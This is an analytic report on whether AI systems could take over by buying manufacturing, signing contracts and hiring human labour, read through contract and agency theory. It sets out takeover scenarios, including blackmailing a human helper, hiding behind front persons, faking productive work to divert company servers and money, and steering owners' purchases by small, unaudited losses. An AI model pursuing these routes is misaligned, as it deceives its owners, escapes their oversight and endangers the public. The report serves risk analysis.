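# AI systems directing existing industry through markets, contracts and hired human labour

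## The argument that an AI could buy what it cannot build

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. Researchers have argued for about two decades over whether this could happen, including whether an AI would have the physical means. An AI is software that runs on computers people own, house and power, and it has no hands, land, mines or factories. Some writers conclude that it could do little while people control the physical world. Others answer that factories already make goods for anyone who pays, so an AI could earn money, place orders, sign contracts and hire people, as many companies without factories do. Such a company designs a product and pays another firm, called a contract manufacturer, to make it.

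### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The journalist Timothy B. Lee stated the objection in 2023 in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. When a reader cited the European conquest of North America as a case of the more intelligent side winning, Lee answered that the Europeans were not inherently smarter. They had brought cannon, muskets and diseases with them, and a party that landed without modern tools would have needed decades to make a gun.

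The obstacle is missing knowledge as well as missing equipment. Replying to readers of a second essay in Understanding AI, Lee pointed out that the information needed for a task rarely sits in one database. It is scattered across a company or an industry, and some of it is tacit, meaning that the workers who have it could not put it into words. In chip-making, for example, the blog post *Silicon Leash* describes a machine that runs slightly hotter than its specification and a morning shift that knows to adjust for it. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC gave American engineers 12 to 18 months of hands-on training in Taiwan to prepare them for its plant in Arizona. Samsung has been trying since 2018 or 2019 to match TSMC's yields, the share of chips that work, and has not caught up despite having identical equipment and a comparable research budget.

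So an AI that learned from text has only the human know-how that people wrote down. The rest is in machines, the habits of organisations and the links between suppliers. Nobody has measured how much that is, but the Samsung case suggests it is a lot, since Samsung does not lack money, engineers or access to the literature.

The objection doesn't settle the matter, because an AI could buy chips as Apple and Nvidia do. Neither company can make advanced chips, so both order them from TSMC and use its know-how without acquiring it. *Silicon Leash* warns about an AI that seizes control by force and then finds that the engineers will not cooperate. An AI that pays for chips doesn't have that problem, at least while the engineers are willing to work for pay.

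### Four premises and three conclusions

For the purchasing reply to work, four things have to be true:

1. The AI can get money.
2. It can contract and employ, or find somebody who will do so on its behalf.
3. The sellers can do the work, and will.
4. Buying gives the AI enough control for its purpose.

One of Lee's readers gave a short version of the reply in the comments on Understanding AI. The reader argued that they could earn money at many remote jobs and spend it on hiring people to act in cities they would never visit, and that an AI could do the same. This report calls what the AI would be buying AI-directed human labour, meaning physical work done by people who follow an AI's instructions, usually for pay. The reader makes a decent case for the first two premises but largely assumes the other two.

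Most of the problems are with the fourth, because how much control is "enough" depends on the AI's goal. People who make the purchasing argument draw at least three different conclusions from it, and they often shift from one to another.

The modest conclusion is that an AI can get particular things made, such as a circuit board or a rack of servers installed in a rented room. The buyer has to be able to specify the thing, check it on arrival and withhold payment if it is wrong. It does not need to control the workshop, because it can go to another if the first one fails.

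A stronger conclusion is that an AI could become a large economic actor. In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander imagined an extreme version, in which economic activity drifts away from human control until no relation is left. A large economic actor has to keep control of what it buys for years and through disputes. To do so it needs what economists call residual control rights, the right to decide how an asset is used in every case the contract does not cover. That right belongs to the asset's owner. Without it, the actor is exposed to hold-up. For example, it pays for a specialised production line in somebody else's factory, and the factory's owner then demands better terms because the line is worth little outside the deal. The owner of an asset must be a legal person, which is a human being or organisation that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue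 and be sued.

The strongest conclusion is that an AI could buy its way to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that nobody else, including states, could stop it. That advantage would have to last even if sellers, employees, banks and governments all turned against the AI. But contracts have value because courts enforce them, and bank balances because banks honour them, so an AI in open conflict with the state would be relying on its enemy to uphold its purchases. The AI could therefore buy a decisive advantage only if it first turned its money into something that keeps working without anyone's consent, such as weapons or machines that can make more machines. The well-known versions of the argument differ mainly in how the AI makes this conversion.

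### Four versions of the reply

In the earliest version of the argument, the AI needs only one set of orders. Yudkowsky (2008), in the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagined an AI that solves a hard problem of molecular design, then emails orders to commercial laboratories that make materials to a customer's specification. It uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to combine what arrives. The result is a crude molecular machine that can build better machines, and after a few rounds of this the AI has its own manufacturing capacity.

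In this story the AI buys only a few parcels and the help of one person. For that part to work, the modest conclusion has to hold only once, with sellers who don't know what they are contributing to. The rest of the route to world-altering power depends on a molecular machine, a technology that did not exist in 2008. The AI would have only some vials if that machine were impossible or took years of laboratory work to get right.

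In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, asked readers of the forum LessWrong what an AI might do without a solution to the molecular problem. MIRI evidently wanted a scenario that depended less on that one step. In its post, *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, it asked for ways to get from an internet-connected computer to substantial physical resources, preferably with technology that ordinary scientists would expect within 15 years.

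One commenter answered that the AI could simply run a good business. The commenter pointed to Walmart and Tesco, which had grown very large through clever use of computing, and argued that an AI afraid of discovery would prefer a slow, lawful rise to a quick gamble. Another asked whether an AI chief executive would control the company or would only have the freedom that people allow a chief executive, which would let it negotiate a merger but not tell a group of scientists to mass-produce nerve gas. The reply was that an AI in charge of a company like Google could buy robot manufacturers and bioengineering firms without saying why, and that outsiders would invent plausible reasons. Both sides have a point. A chief executive has wide discretion over anything that looks like business, but that discretion ends roughly where the staff recognise a crime, so an AI would have a lot of room to grow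 and much less to build weapons.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide from 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The AI would use the last for "making money to spend on taking over the world". In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI improves itself until it has all six, prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and acts openly only at the end.

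Much of Bostrom's argument depends on how he defines "superpower". *Superintelligence 8* counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with an economic superpower would therefore be more productive than all the firms on Earth combined, and there is little reason to doubt that it could buy what it wanted. The objection from physical capital concerns whether software that starts with no assets could reach that level, which the definition leaves open. Bostrom's answer is that the AI would first go through a stage of self-improvement, so his version of the argument also depends on something other than purchasing.

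In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky based his argument on the number of AIs rather than on superhuman abilities. He assumed an AI no more capable than a person working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. By the estimates he used, the computing power that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware to run more copies.

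Karnofsky then fills in the other premises, in a part of his post he calls necessarily speculative. The AIs recruit human allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies rent servers and acquire property, on which the AIs set up a headquarters where they can do research and build factories, safe from shutdown. Because the headquarters "would officially be human property", the authorities would have trouble detecting the danger. In time the site grows strong enough that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The headquarters is the conversion step in Karnofsky's argument, where the AIs turn money into power that no longer depends on sellers.

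The arithmetic estimates how much work the copies could offer, but not what anybody would pay for it. Several hundred million new programmers and analysts would push down the price of programming and analysis. Trading profits have a similar limit, since they come largely from other traders' losses. A reader of Understanding AI added that businesspeople with the same AI systems will have taken the easy opportunities already. Karnofsky's response to the general worry about competition is that rival AIs do not protect anyone if they side with each other against humans. Much therefore depends on whether AIs in different companies would collude. If they would, their combined resources are what matter; if not, a rogue AI is one bidder among many, and the others have owners who can take legal action.

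Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), AIs would first get money and pay people to act for them, or steal secrets and blackmail people. They would then hack the systems that run critical infrastructure, and finally control machinery and robots directly.

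Yudkowsky and Soares cite Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X, as evidence that the first step is possible. It asked its audience for money to hire a server, and it came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. The case shows that people will give a chatbot money for fun, but it is weaker evidence of purchasing power. The value of a large holding in a thinly traded coin is calculated by multiplying the quoted price by the number of coins, and no buyer will pay that price for all of them.

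*Resources for Part II*, on the book's companion website, says that the book's scenario is not a prediction and that many paths lead to the same outcome. It compares the AI to the chess program Stockfish, whose moves against a human opponent nobody can predict, though everybody knows it will win. But chess players start with the same pieces, and Lee's objection is that the AI starts with none. The book does address this objection. The companion page *Resources for Chapter 6* lists "stuck inside a computer" among the objections that the chapter takes up, and the book answers that the AI could use payment, blackmail and hacking. Confidence that the AI would win therefore has to rest on how well those routes would work, rather than on the chess analogy.

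### Slow, visible and revocable help

Replying to Karnofsky's post in Understanding AI, Lee addressed the argument at its strongest by supposing that the AI already has a trillion dollars and virtual manpower equal to a million workers. He argued that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. Workers with the right skills will figure out what they are building, and some will report it. A remote island needs ports and airports before it can have factories, and the US government will notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could produce many small arms, but a global war requires heavier equipment.

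In this passage, Lee accepts all of the first premise, most of the second, and the modest conclusion, including the part about small arms. But Lee denies that sellers and workers would keep cooperating with a project on the scale the strongest conclusion requires.

Lee's critics replied that workers often do not know what they are working on. One described an Amazon warehouse controlled by a rogue AI. The staff already take items off shelves and pack them at a machine's direction, so they would ship whatever the AI chose, wherever it chose, without knowing the purpose. Lee liked the example but could not see how anyone gets from swarms of consumer drones to ruling the world. Perhaps secrecy depends on how strange the order looks. Dividing a job among suppliers hides its purpose well when each part resembles ordinary commerce, and a great deal of ordinary commerce is useful to an AI that wants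 computers, buildings and cash. A missile plant is harder to disguise, because somebody eventually has to assemble the missile.

The need to build and test also limits how fast an AI could get something new. Lee's example is a rocket. A million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed could design one much faster than a human team could, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader objected that engineers get skyscrapers right the first time, from calculation alone. That is true of skyscrapers because they rest on a long record of earlier buildings, but it is less true of anything new. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from initial design to production at scale, even though its customers were governments with a great deal of money and no need to hide. A buyer can therefore get existing goods about as fast as anyone else, but has to wait for prototypes of a novel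 weapon. Most of the scenarios behind the argument's strongest conclusion call for novel weapons.

People can also withdraw the help they sell, and governments can freeze accounts and block transfers. An AI that held its own territory would escape those controls but would face blockade and sanctions. Lee doubted in Understanding AI that persuasion could make up for these limits, since people trust those they know and have met, and an AI starts with no friends and no face. Convincing synthetic voices and video have made the lack of a face less of an obstacle. It still seems right that people trust those they know, but this matters less for a purchase than for a conspiracy, because most suppliers have never met most of their customers.

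Automation could weaken all of these replies. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that the ability to buy results in the real world will rise dramatically as AI makes capital a more general substitute for human labour. Lee's safeguards depend largely on people, such as the welder who wonders what the part is for and the official who wants to meet the boss. A supplier that has automated its sales desk and its shop floor has fewer such people. How quickly that happens depends on robots as well as software, so the sceptics' case is stronger for an AI trying to buy what it cannot build in today's economy than in a heavily automated one.

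### Acting for an owner and acting for itself

Everything so far has concerned an AI acting for itself, one that buys, sells or hires for aims that no person or company has given it. The AI systems that companies now use for purchasing and sales, including the AI-run shops of the past two years, are meant to act for an owner. They use the money and legal standing of a person or company that can dismiss them. The two kinds of AI would place similar orders and write similar emails, but they would face largely different obstacles.

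An AI acting for an owner can use the owner's bank account, company registration and credit history. Banks, employers and some sellers must verify who their customers or workers are, and when they check, they find a real firm. Such an AI can be stopped by its own incompetence (choosing bad suppliers, falling for fraud, mispricing its goods) or by the caution of its owner, who sets spending limits and reads the accounts. Economists would call the owner the principal, who wants a task done, and the AI the agent, which does the task but has interests and information of its own. When the AI hires a contractor, it acts as the principal and can rely on the owner's right to sue.

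An AI acting for itself has none of this. Since the law does not treat it as a legal person, it needs a front person, a human who lends a name, signature or account to someone else who makes the decisions. This gets the AI past the identity check, but the front person then legally owns everything. Karnofsky counted it as an advantage that his hidden headquarters would officially be human property, though it is also a weakness. If the front person decides to sell the building, the AI cannot go to court without revealing what it is, and it would have no standing if it did. It can only offer more money, make threats or rely on whatever loyalty it has inspired, and a front person who realises this can demand higher pay.

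An in-between case may be the most worrying. In Karnofsky's post, AIs that already work for a company create "fakery" to appear busy with profitable work while they use the servers for their own ends and send money to outside accounts. Such an AI is acting for itself by the definition above, but with its owner's standing. It passes identity checks because its owner passes them, and it needs no front person until it tries to hold something outside the firm. Audits, spending limits and the risk of dismissal stand in its way, as they do for a dishonest finance director, but human embezzlers have sometimes evaded all of these for years.

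The record of AI systems that trade on a company's behalf is direct evidence of whether an AI can earn money and manage suppliers, since an AI acting for itself would need the same skills. It reveals almost nothing about whether an AI could keep a front person honest. But if owners come to trust these systems enough to stop reading the accounts, an AI with aims of its own would have less need of a front person.

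## What economic theory says a buyer controls

Since the 1930s, economists have asked why anyone owns a factory or keeps employees if markets can supply almost anything. Their answers describe when a buyer does better to own something than to order it, so they bear directly on the premise that buying would give an AI enough control.

### Instructions instead of prices

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, observed that a workman moves from one department of a firm to another because somebody tells him to, not because the wages are higher there. He asked why instructions direct so much of the economy when prices could in principle do so, and answered that using prices has costs. A buyer has to find out what the prices are, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange.

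A buyer signing a long contract often doesn't know which of several things it will want done in six months. The choice will matter to the buyer but may not matter to the seller, so the two agree on limits and leave the buyer to fill in the details later. In an employment contract, for example, the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Coase thought this flexibility mattered more for labour than for goods, since a buyer of goods can usually state the main items in advance.

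Some of what an AI might want is therefore much easier to order than the rest. It can order a circuit board by sending a design file to a manufacturer it has never dealt with. But if it needs a technician to spend a month getting an unreliable machine to work, it can't list every step in advance, so it would need the right to give instructions as the work goes on. Coase's argument doesn't require whoever gives the instructions to be human or physically present.

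An employer's authority is limited, though. Coase noted that a contract setting no limits on the employer's powers would be voluntary slavery, and cited a legal writer who held that it would be void. A buyer who owns a lathe can decide every use of it that no contract lists, but cannot acquire the same control over the person who operates it.

### A part worth 100

Coase's costs are mostly an inconvenience, but the economist Oliver Williamson, whose Nobel lecture was *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), identified one that can prevent a deal. His fellow laureate Oliver Hart uses a coal mine to explain it in an article by the bank UBS. At first, many power companies could build a plant beside the mine, so the mine's owner is in a competitive market. Once one company has built there, it and the mine's owner must deal mostly with each other. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation",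 and it makes hold-up possible.

Hold-up can stop a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose a part is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 10 to make, plus 60 for a mould that is useless for any other customer. The deal would create 100 − 10 − 60 = 30, so both sides could gain. But if they settle the price after the mould is made, the supplier can't recover the 60, and the two bargain over the remaining 100 − 10 = 90. An even split gives the supplier 45, which is 15 less than the mould cost, so a supplier who expects this refuses the order.

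Fixing the price in advance works only if the buyer and supplier can describe the part completely beforehand and a court will hold them to the description. Any price between 70 and 100 would then cover the supplier's costs and leave the buyer no worse off. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) studies the case in which production decisions are too complicated to specify ahead of time, although the parties can agree on them easily once they know the circumstances. For example, if a buyer who signed at 85 later wants a different connector and the contract doesn't cover connectors, the two have to bargain again.

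Who wins that bargaining depends on who has the residual control rights. In Grossman and Hart's simplest example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies. The book sells well, and the publisher wants a second print run that the contract doesn't mention. The owner of the press decides whether to print it, and can charge accordingly.

On this view, a firm consists of the assets it owns, and job titles matter little. Grossman and Hart treat a contractor who works entirely with the buyer's tools and other assets just like an employee. In eighteenth-century shoemaking, for example, people first sewed shoes at home and later did it on a factory owner's machines. The owner might have paid by the piece both times, but he had more control once they used his machines. By this reasoning, how much an AI controls when it hires people through the internet depends mainly on whose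 machines they use.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, explain how control over machines gives an owner influence over people. They assume that an owner's only right is to keep others from using the asset. This right lets the owner dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer who dislikes one worker at a supplier can only drop the whole supplier, including its staff and equipment.

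Their example involves a yacht. A chef can learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100. The skill would be worth 240, but only to one tycoon and only on the yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 with the skipper and the tycoon. His third is 80, which is less than the cost, so he doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so the chef only has to split the 240 with the tycoon. His half is 120, which covers the cost. So people put effort into pleasing whoever controls the thing they need for their work. A machinist in somebody else's workshop has good reason to please the workshop's owner, and much less reason to learn a customer's peculiar requirements, whether or not that customer is an AI.

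### Repairing the deal

Several arrangements would save the order for the part, but they differ in who bears the risk and what they require of an AI buyer.

| Arrangement | Supplier's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier pays for the mould, price settled afterwards | −15 | 45 |
| Buyer advances 30 towards the mould | 15 | 15 |
| Buyer pays for the mould and can take it elsewhere | about 0 | about 30 |
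| Buyer pays for the mould but cannot get it back | 45 | −15 |

A deposit is the least demanding fix. If the buyer advances 30, the supplier has only 30 of its own at stake, which the 45 it receives later covers. Any advance between 15 and 45 would work. An AI with money can pay the deposit, but the supplier then has the 30 before it has bought a mould, and an AI that has never seen the workshop must take somebody's word that the mould exists.

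Alternatively, the buyer pays the full 60 and owns the mould, as Apple owns much of the tooling in its suppliers' factories. The mould suits only one buyer, but any competent workshop can use it. A supplier that demands more money risks losing the work to a rival, and with enough rivals the price falls towards the 10 that the part costs to make.

All of this depends on the buyer being able to remove the mould from the supplier's workshop. If the supplier won't release it, the two sides bargain over the same 90 as before. The buyer gets 45 after spending 60, so the buyer now bears the loss of 15 instead of the supplier. A company whose AI placed the order can take legal action to recover the mould. An AI acting for itself would own the mould only through a front person, so it would face hold-up from both the workshop and the front person.

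Undisputed title does not protect an owner against a hostile state. Grossman and Hart's definition of an owner's rights excludes whatever the government or anybody else has "taken by force".

Repeat dealing does not require ownership. Suppose the two agree on a price of 85, which gives each side 15, and every order needs a new mould. Once the mould exists, the buyer can push the price down to 55. The buyer then makes 45 on this order instead of 15, but loses 15 on each later order if the supplier never deals with it again. The buyer gains from cheating only if it expects fewer than three orders in all, so the supplier can trust a buyer whose chance of coming back after each order is at least two in three.

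This is awkward for an AI that somebody might soon switch off or replace. If the AI acts for a company, the supplier can look at the company's record instead. An AI acting for itself could build its own record under a trading name by paying its bills on time for a few years. But reputation protects suppliers only while the buyer wants to keep buying from them. An AI that planned to stop needing suppliers would have a strong incentive to cheat on its last order, and they could guard against this only if they knew which order was the last.

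The most thorough solution is to buy the supplier. One owner then controls both the part and the mould and has nobody to bargain with over the connector. But the supplier's manager loses control, and with it a share of any later gains, so he has less reason to make the efforts that no contract can require. Explaining this drawback was Grossman and Hart's main contribution. The new owner can't restore that incentive by promising to intervene only when necessary. Residual rights cover whatever nobody thought to list, so nobody can write an enforceable promise about when to use them.

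Merger therefore suits a buyer whose own investments matter more than the supplier's. An AI that is very good at design but knows little about the shop floor is often in the opposite position. It needs the unwritten know-how of the supplier's staff, and a takeover weakens their reasons to use it. Merger is also the most legally demanding option for the buyer, because somebody has to hold the shares, satisfy the lenders and appoint the managers.

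### Paying for work the buyer cannot watch

The calculations so far assume that each side can see what the other has done. A buyer that only receives messages and files often can't, which makes it a principal with unusually little information about its agents' work. The natural remedy, paying for results, can make things worse, as *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains.

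Their opening example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and speech. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece turn out more pieces of lower quality if their employer can't easily judge quality. If the employer does check quality, they may still get the extra output by abusing the machines.

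In the model, a worker has several tasks and gets a fixed wage plus a rate for each thing the employer measures. The burden on the worker depends on the total attention the job takes, so a higher rate on one task pulls attention away from the others. Tying pay to a noisy measure also exposes the worker to risk. With one such measure, the cost of that risk is ½*r*α²σ², where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, α the rate of pay and σ² the variance of the measurement error, so doubling the rate quadruples the cost. The model implies that an employer should pay less for any one result when the others are harder to measure, and in some cases should pay only a flat wage, even when good measures of output exist.

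A flat wage isn't enough on its own, so employers usually combine it with restrictions. For instance, they forbid other paid work during office hours so that employees have fewer distractions. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such rules can substitute for performance pay. But the rules are hard to enforce from far away, so Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that people who work from home will depend more on performance pay than people in an office.

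An AI that directs people over the internet is like an employer whose whole staff works from home. It will tend to pay by results, and it will do well where results are easy to check, such as whether a courier delivered a parcel or a circuit board passed an electrical test. It will do badly with work such as maintaining equipment, keeping a clean room clean or training a new colleague, where the damage from neglect shows up months later and has several possible causes. Factories need a great deal of this kind of work.

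The AI has partial remedies. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, which suggests paying assemblers for each accepted unit and an inspector a flat wage. The AI could also hire two inspectors who don't know each other and compare their reports. It could watch every camera and sensor in the building at once, all night, which no human manager can do. This may be a large advantage, but it covers only what the sensors pick up, and workers who know where the cameras are may avoid them.

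Buying the factory would not in itself let the buyer observe more of what happens there. Grossman and Hart assume that a customer could have arranged by contract any audit that an owner can order. They allow one exception, which is that if the contract doesn't cover the right to audit, that right may belong to whoever owns the factory.

### Owners who sign without reading

The same problem arises one level up, when a company lets an AI do its purchasing. The human owner is the principal and the AI is the agent. The owner keeps every legal right, including the right to switch the AI off, but how useful those rights are depends on whether the owner also has real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes real authority, which is effective control over what happens, from formal authority, which is the right to decide. A boss who knows nothing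 about a proposal generally approves it, because overruling a better-informed subordinate would probably make things worse. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority.

In Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's model, an owner and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects to find the best one. If the owner finds out which project is best, the owner picks it. If only the subordinate finds out, the owner approves whatever the subordinate prefers. If neither finds out, no project goes ahead. So the subordinate decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, where *E* is the owner's chance of finding out and *e* is the subordinate's.

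In an invented example, the best purchase is worth 100 to the owner, and the buyer's favourite is worth 80 on average. With a human buyer, the owner is informed half the time and the buyer 60% of the time. The buyer decides the 30% of cases in which only the buyer is informed, and the owner expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 74. If an AI that is informed 95% of the time replaces the human, and the owner looks into only one case in twenty, the AI decides about 90% of cases. The owner then has almost no real authority but expects a little over 77, with far less work.

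The owner also has less reason to go back to checking. Finding out the best purchase was worth 52 more on average than leaving the choice to the human buyer, but is worth 24 more than leaving it to the AI. A more capable assistant makes supervision less valuable even if its aims are no closer to the owner's.

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority from a boss to subordinates, and automated purchasing meets most of them. A boss with too many subordinates can't study what each of them proposes. Urgent decisions leave no time to investigate. Bosses also supervise less closely when they have a good measure of performance, and the money a purchasing department saves is an unusually good one. When Aghion and Tirole wrote, companies already very often delegated purchasing to their divisions.

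One economic argument for leaving subordinates alone probably doesn't apply to AI. Close supervision stifles initiative in people because an employee who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. There is little sign that AI systems reduce their effort in this way. An owner could therefore inspect an AI's decisions much more closely than a person's without losing much, and an owner who doesn't do so is leaving the AI alone for convenience.

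Owners can also let the AI act first and reverse its decisions later. Reversal costs something, so it is worthwhile only when the loss is large. An AI with aims of its own could therefore favour a slightly worse supplier a thousand times, as long as each loss is too small to justify a reversal. Embezzlement is easier to deal with because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, and more checking straightforwardly improves behaviour. Auditors are good at finding payments to fictitious firms, but much worse at noticing that a real supplier was the second-best choice.

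### Can control drift away for good?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the much larger claim that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI plotting to take it. In its economic scenario, companies come under pressure to let AI systems choose investments and suppliers because the systems decide faster and better. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind, and AI labour becomes too fast, large and complex for people to supervise. Markets then serve human wants less and less. People may remain comfortable but no longer steer the economy or, in the worse case, AI systems may outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

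The theory of real authority supports the first step of this quite well. The owner in the example handed over 90% of the decisions voluntarily, without an AI having to deceive anyone, and an owner who refused would have earned less.

But the result depends on how close the AI's aims are to the owner's. If the AI's favourite purchase is worth 70 to the owner instead of 80, the attentive owner with the human buyer expects 71 and the inattentive one with the AI only about 68. Below a break-even point of just under 75, competition favours the firms that check, leaving out the cost of the owner's time. This counts against the idea that competition always rewards the loosest oversight, but less than it seems to, because Aghion and Tirole assume that the owner knows how far the AI's aims diverge from their own. An owner who believes the AI's favourite purchase is worth 80 when it is worth 60 will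 delegate and lose money, possibly for a long time before noticing.

The theory gives less support to the claim that the loss would be permanent. An owner who only approves proposals still has formal authority and can take the decisions back. The owner also still gets the profits, since the right to control an asset is separate from the right to its income, as Hart and Moore point out. The drift would become irreversible only if taking back control became impractical. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this could happen because people stop investing in human skills for tasks they expect AI to take over. For example, a manufacturer that got rid of its buyers five years ago still has the right to overrule the AI but no longer employs anyone who knows what a casting should cost.

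Part of the claim is that most people could lose influence even if every purchasing system served its owner perfectly, because they would no longer earn wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP and that payments for labour had stayed near 60% for over a century. If wages collapse, most people lose their say over what the economy produces, unless they own capital or the state redistributes income.

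*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technology will progress without interruption. Given the pace of AI in 2026, that assumption seems more reasonable than most. The scenario's weaker assumption is that real authority will turn into permanent control, which requires owners, voters and governments all to leave their formal rights unused for many years while the effects become more visible.

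### What gets cheaper and what doesn't

How far this goes depends on which obstacles AI removes. The obstacles Coase listed include learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. These tasks are mostly office work, and in *The Coasean Singularity?* Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to do them at very low cost. Human negotiators want to finish, but an AI can hold many negotiations at once and keep them open for months, since its main constraint is computing power.

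A technology that makes it cheaper to deal with suppliers can lead firms to buy more or to own more, because it may also make a firm cheaper to run. Coase noticed that the telephone did both, so it could make firms either smaller or larger. The same must be true of AI, which can manage a factory's schedule as well as negotiate with its suppliers. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but the direction will probably differ by industry.

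Search helps mainly before the deal, whereas Williamson's transformation happens after suppliers have finished competing for it. An AI can ask five hundred workshops for a quote and get an excellent price on a part, but once one workshop has the mould, the others are useful only if the buyer can move it.

Grossman and Hart give two reasons why contracts leave things out. Some matters are too complex to describe in advance, and courts can't verify others, such as how hard a manager tried. An AI that drafts contracts tirelessly should make real progress with the first problem. It might have thought of the connector and several thousand other contingencies, and priced them all. It can't do much about the second problem, because the buyer can't enforce a clause if no court can verify whether it was met.

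An AI working for a person has a similar problem with its own instructions. Shahidi and colleagues observe that people can't fully state what they want, and that the AI may misread what they do state. In their example, someone selling a house cares mostly about price and speed, while someone buying one cares about schools, noise, light, commuting and dozens of other things. If that holds generally, companies should find it easier to trust an AI with sales than with complicated purchases.

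Shahidi and colleagues also count enforcing contracts and verifying identity among the costs that AI will lower. Lower enforcement costs are plausible for deals between programs, where the parties can commit their software in advance to behave in a certain way. It is hard to see how AI would lower the cost of recovering a mould from a locked workshop, which takes a court order and someone to collect it. On identity, their detailed discussion is more pessimistic than their summary. AI systems can imitate people, and one party can pose as many. The remedies they describe, such as biometric proof that an account belongs to a unique human, need mass adoption before they work. A supplier deciding whether to trust an unknown customer might therefore have less reliable evidence than before.

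Sellers can also say no, and may do so more often if AI makes negotiating easy. When AI let people write tailored job applications with almost no effort, employers received floods of them and found it harder to pick anyone. The same could happen with requests for quotes. A careful enquiry used to show that a customer was serious, because it took an afternoon to write. If a workshop gets ten thousand enquiries a week, it will probably ignore strangers or charge for a reply. Some online platforms already use lawsuits and terms of service to keep outside AI systems away, and the internet company Cloudflare lets websites charge those systems for access. A buyer with money can get past such measures, but they bring back some of the effort and expense that AI was supposed to remove.

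### Talent, and goods in short supply

Some things are hard to buy even when the seller is willing and the contract is good. Skilled people are the clearest example. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has dominated the business. A century earlier, the Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat the well-funded Samuel Langley to powered flight.

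Part of the reason is that people without talent in a field find it hard to recognise in others, so rich outsiders often hire the wrong people. Outstanding people are also rare, and many care more about the work than the pay. Residual control rights don't help because they apply to equipment, so they let the owner of a laboratory lock a scientist out but not make her have an idea.

An AI buyer might avoid much of this. It could do the design and analysis itself, and a company with one excellent AI engineer can run as many copies as it has computers for. It would also judge engineers better than most investors do, at least on their written work. It would still have to hire people with practical skills, such as a toolmaker who can hear that a cutter is about to fail. Such people are hard to assess from a distance and reluctant to move, and the AI can't copy them. If anything, cheap AI engineering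 makes them scarcer relative to everything else, so they may be able to charge more.

A simpler problem is that large orders raise the price. Suppose that a 1% rise in price makes producers expand by 0.2% and existing customers cut back by 0.3%. To get a tenth of the market, a newcomer then has to push the price up by about 20%, and it pays the higher price on the whole order. If producers have time to build, so that they expand by 2% instead of 0.2%, the same order raises the price by a little over 4%. The present shortage of memory chips is an example of the first case, where producers cannot expand quickly, and an AI that wanted to multiply its own copies would be buying in such markets.

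Prices rise even sooner if sellers know who is buying and why. Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously, and Shahidi and colleagues use the case to show how anonymity can keep sellers from exploiting a buyer's plans. A landowner who knew about the park and held the last plot in the middle of it could have demanded almost any price. An AI could hide its identity in the same way by splitting its orders, but its total demand would still raise the price. To keep the price down, it would also have to buy slowly, over the years that producers need to add capacity, which would give banks, competitors and governments more time to notice.

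## Estimates of what AI-directed human labour could produce

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots take over the work. Davidson and Hadshar call it a "rough research note" and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

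### Where the tenfold figure comes from

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical industry to grow in three stages once AI can do people's mental work. At first, AI systems direct human workers. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Eventually, atomic-scale machines build things faster than any factory could. In Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill still describe AI-directed human labour as the first stage.

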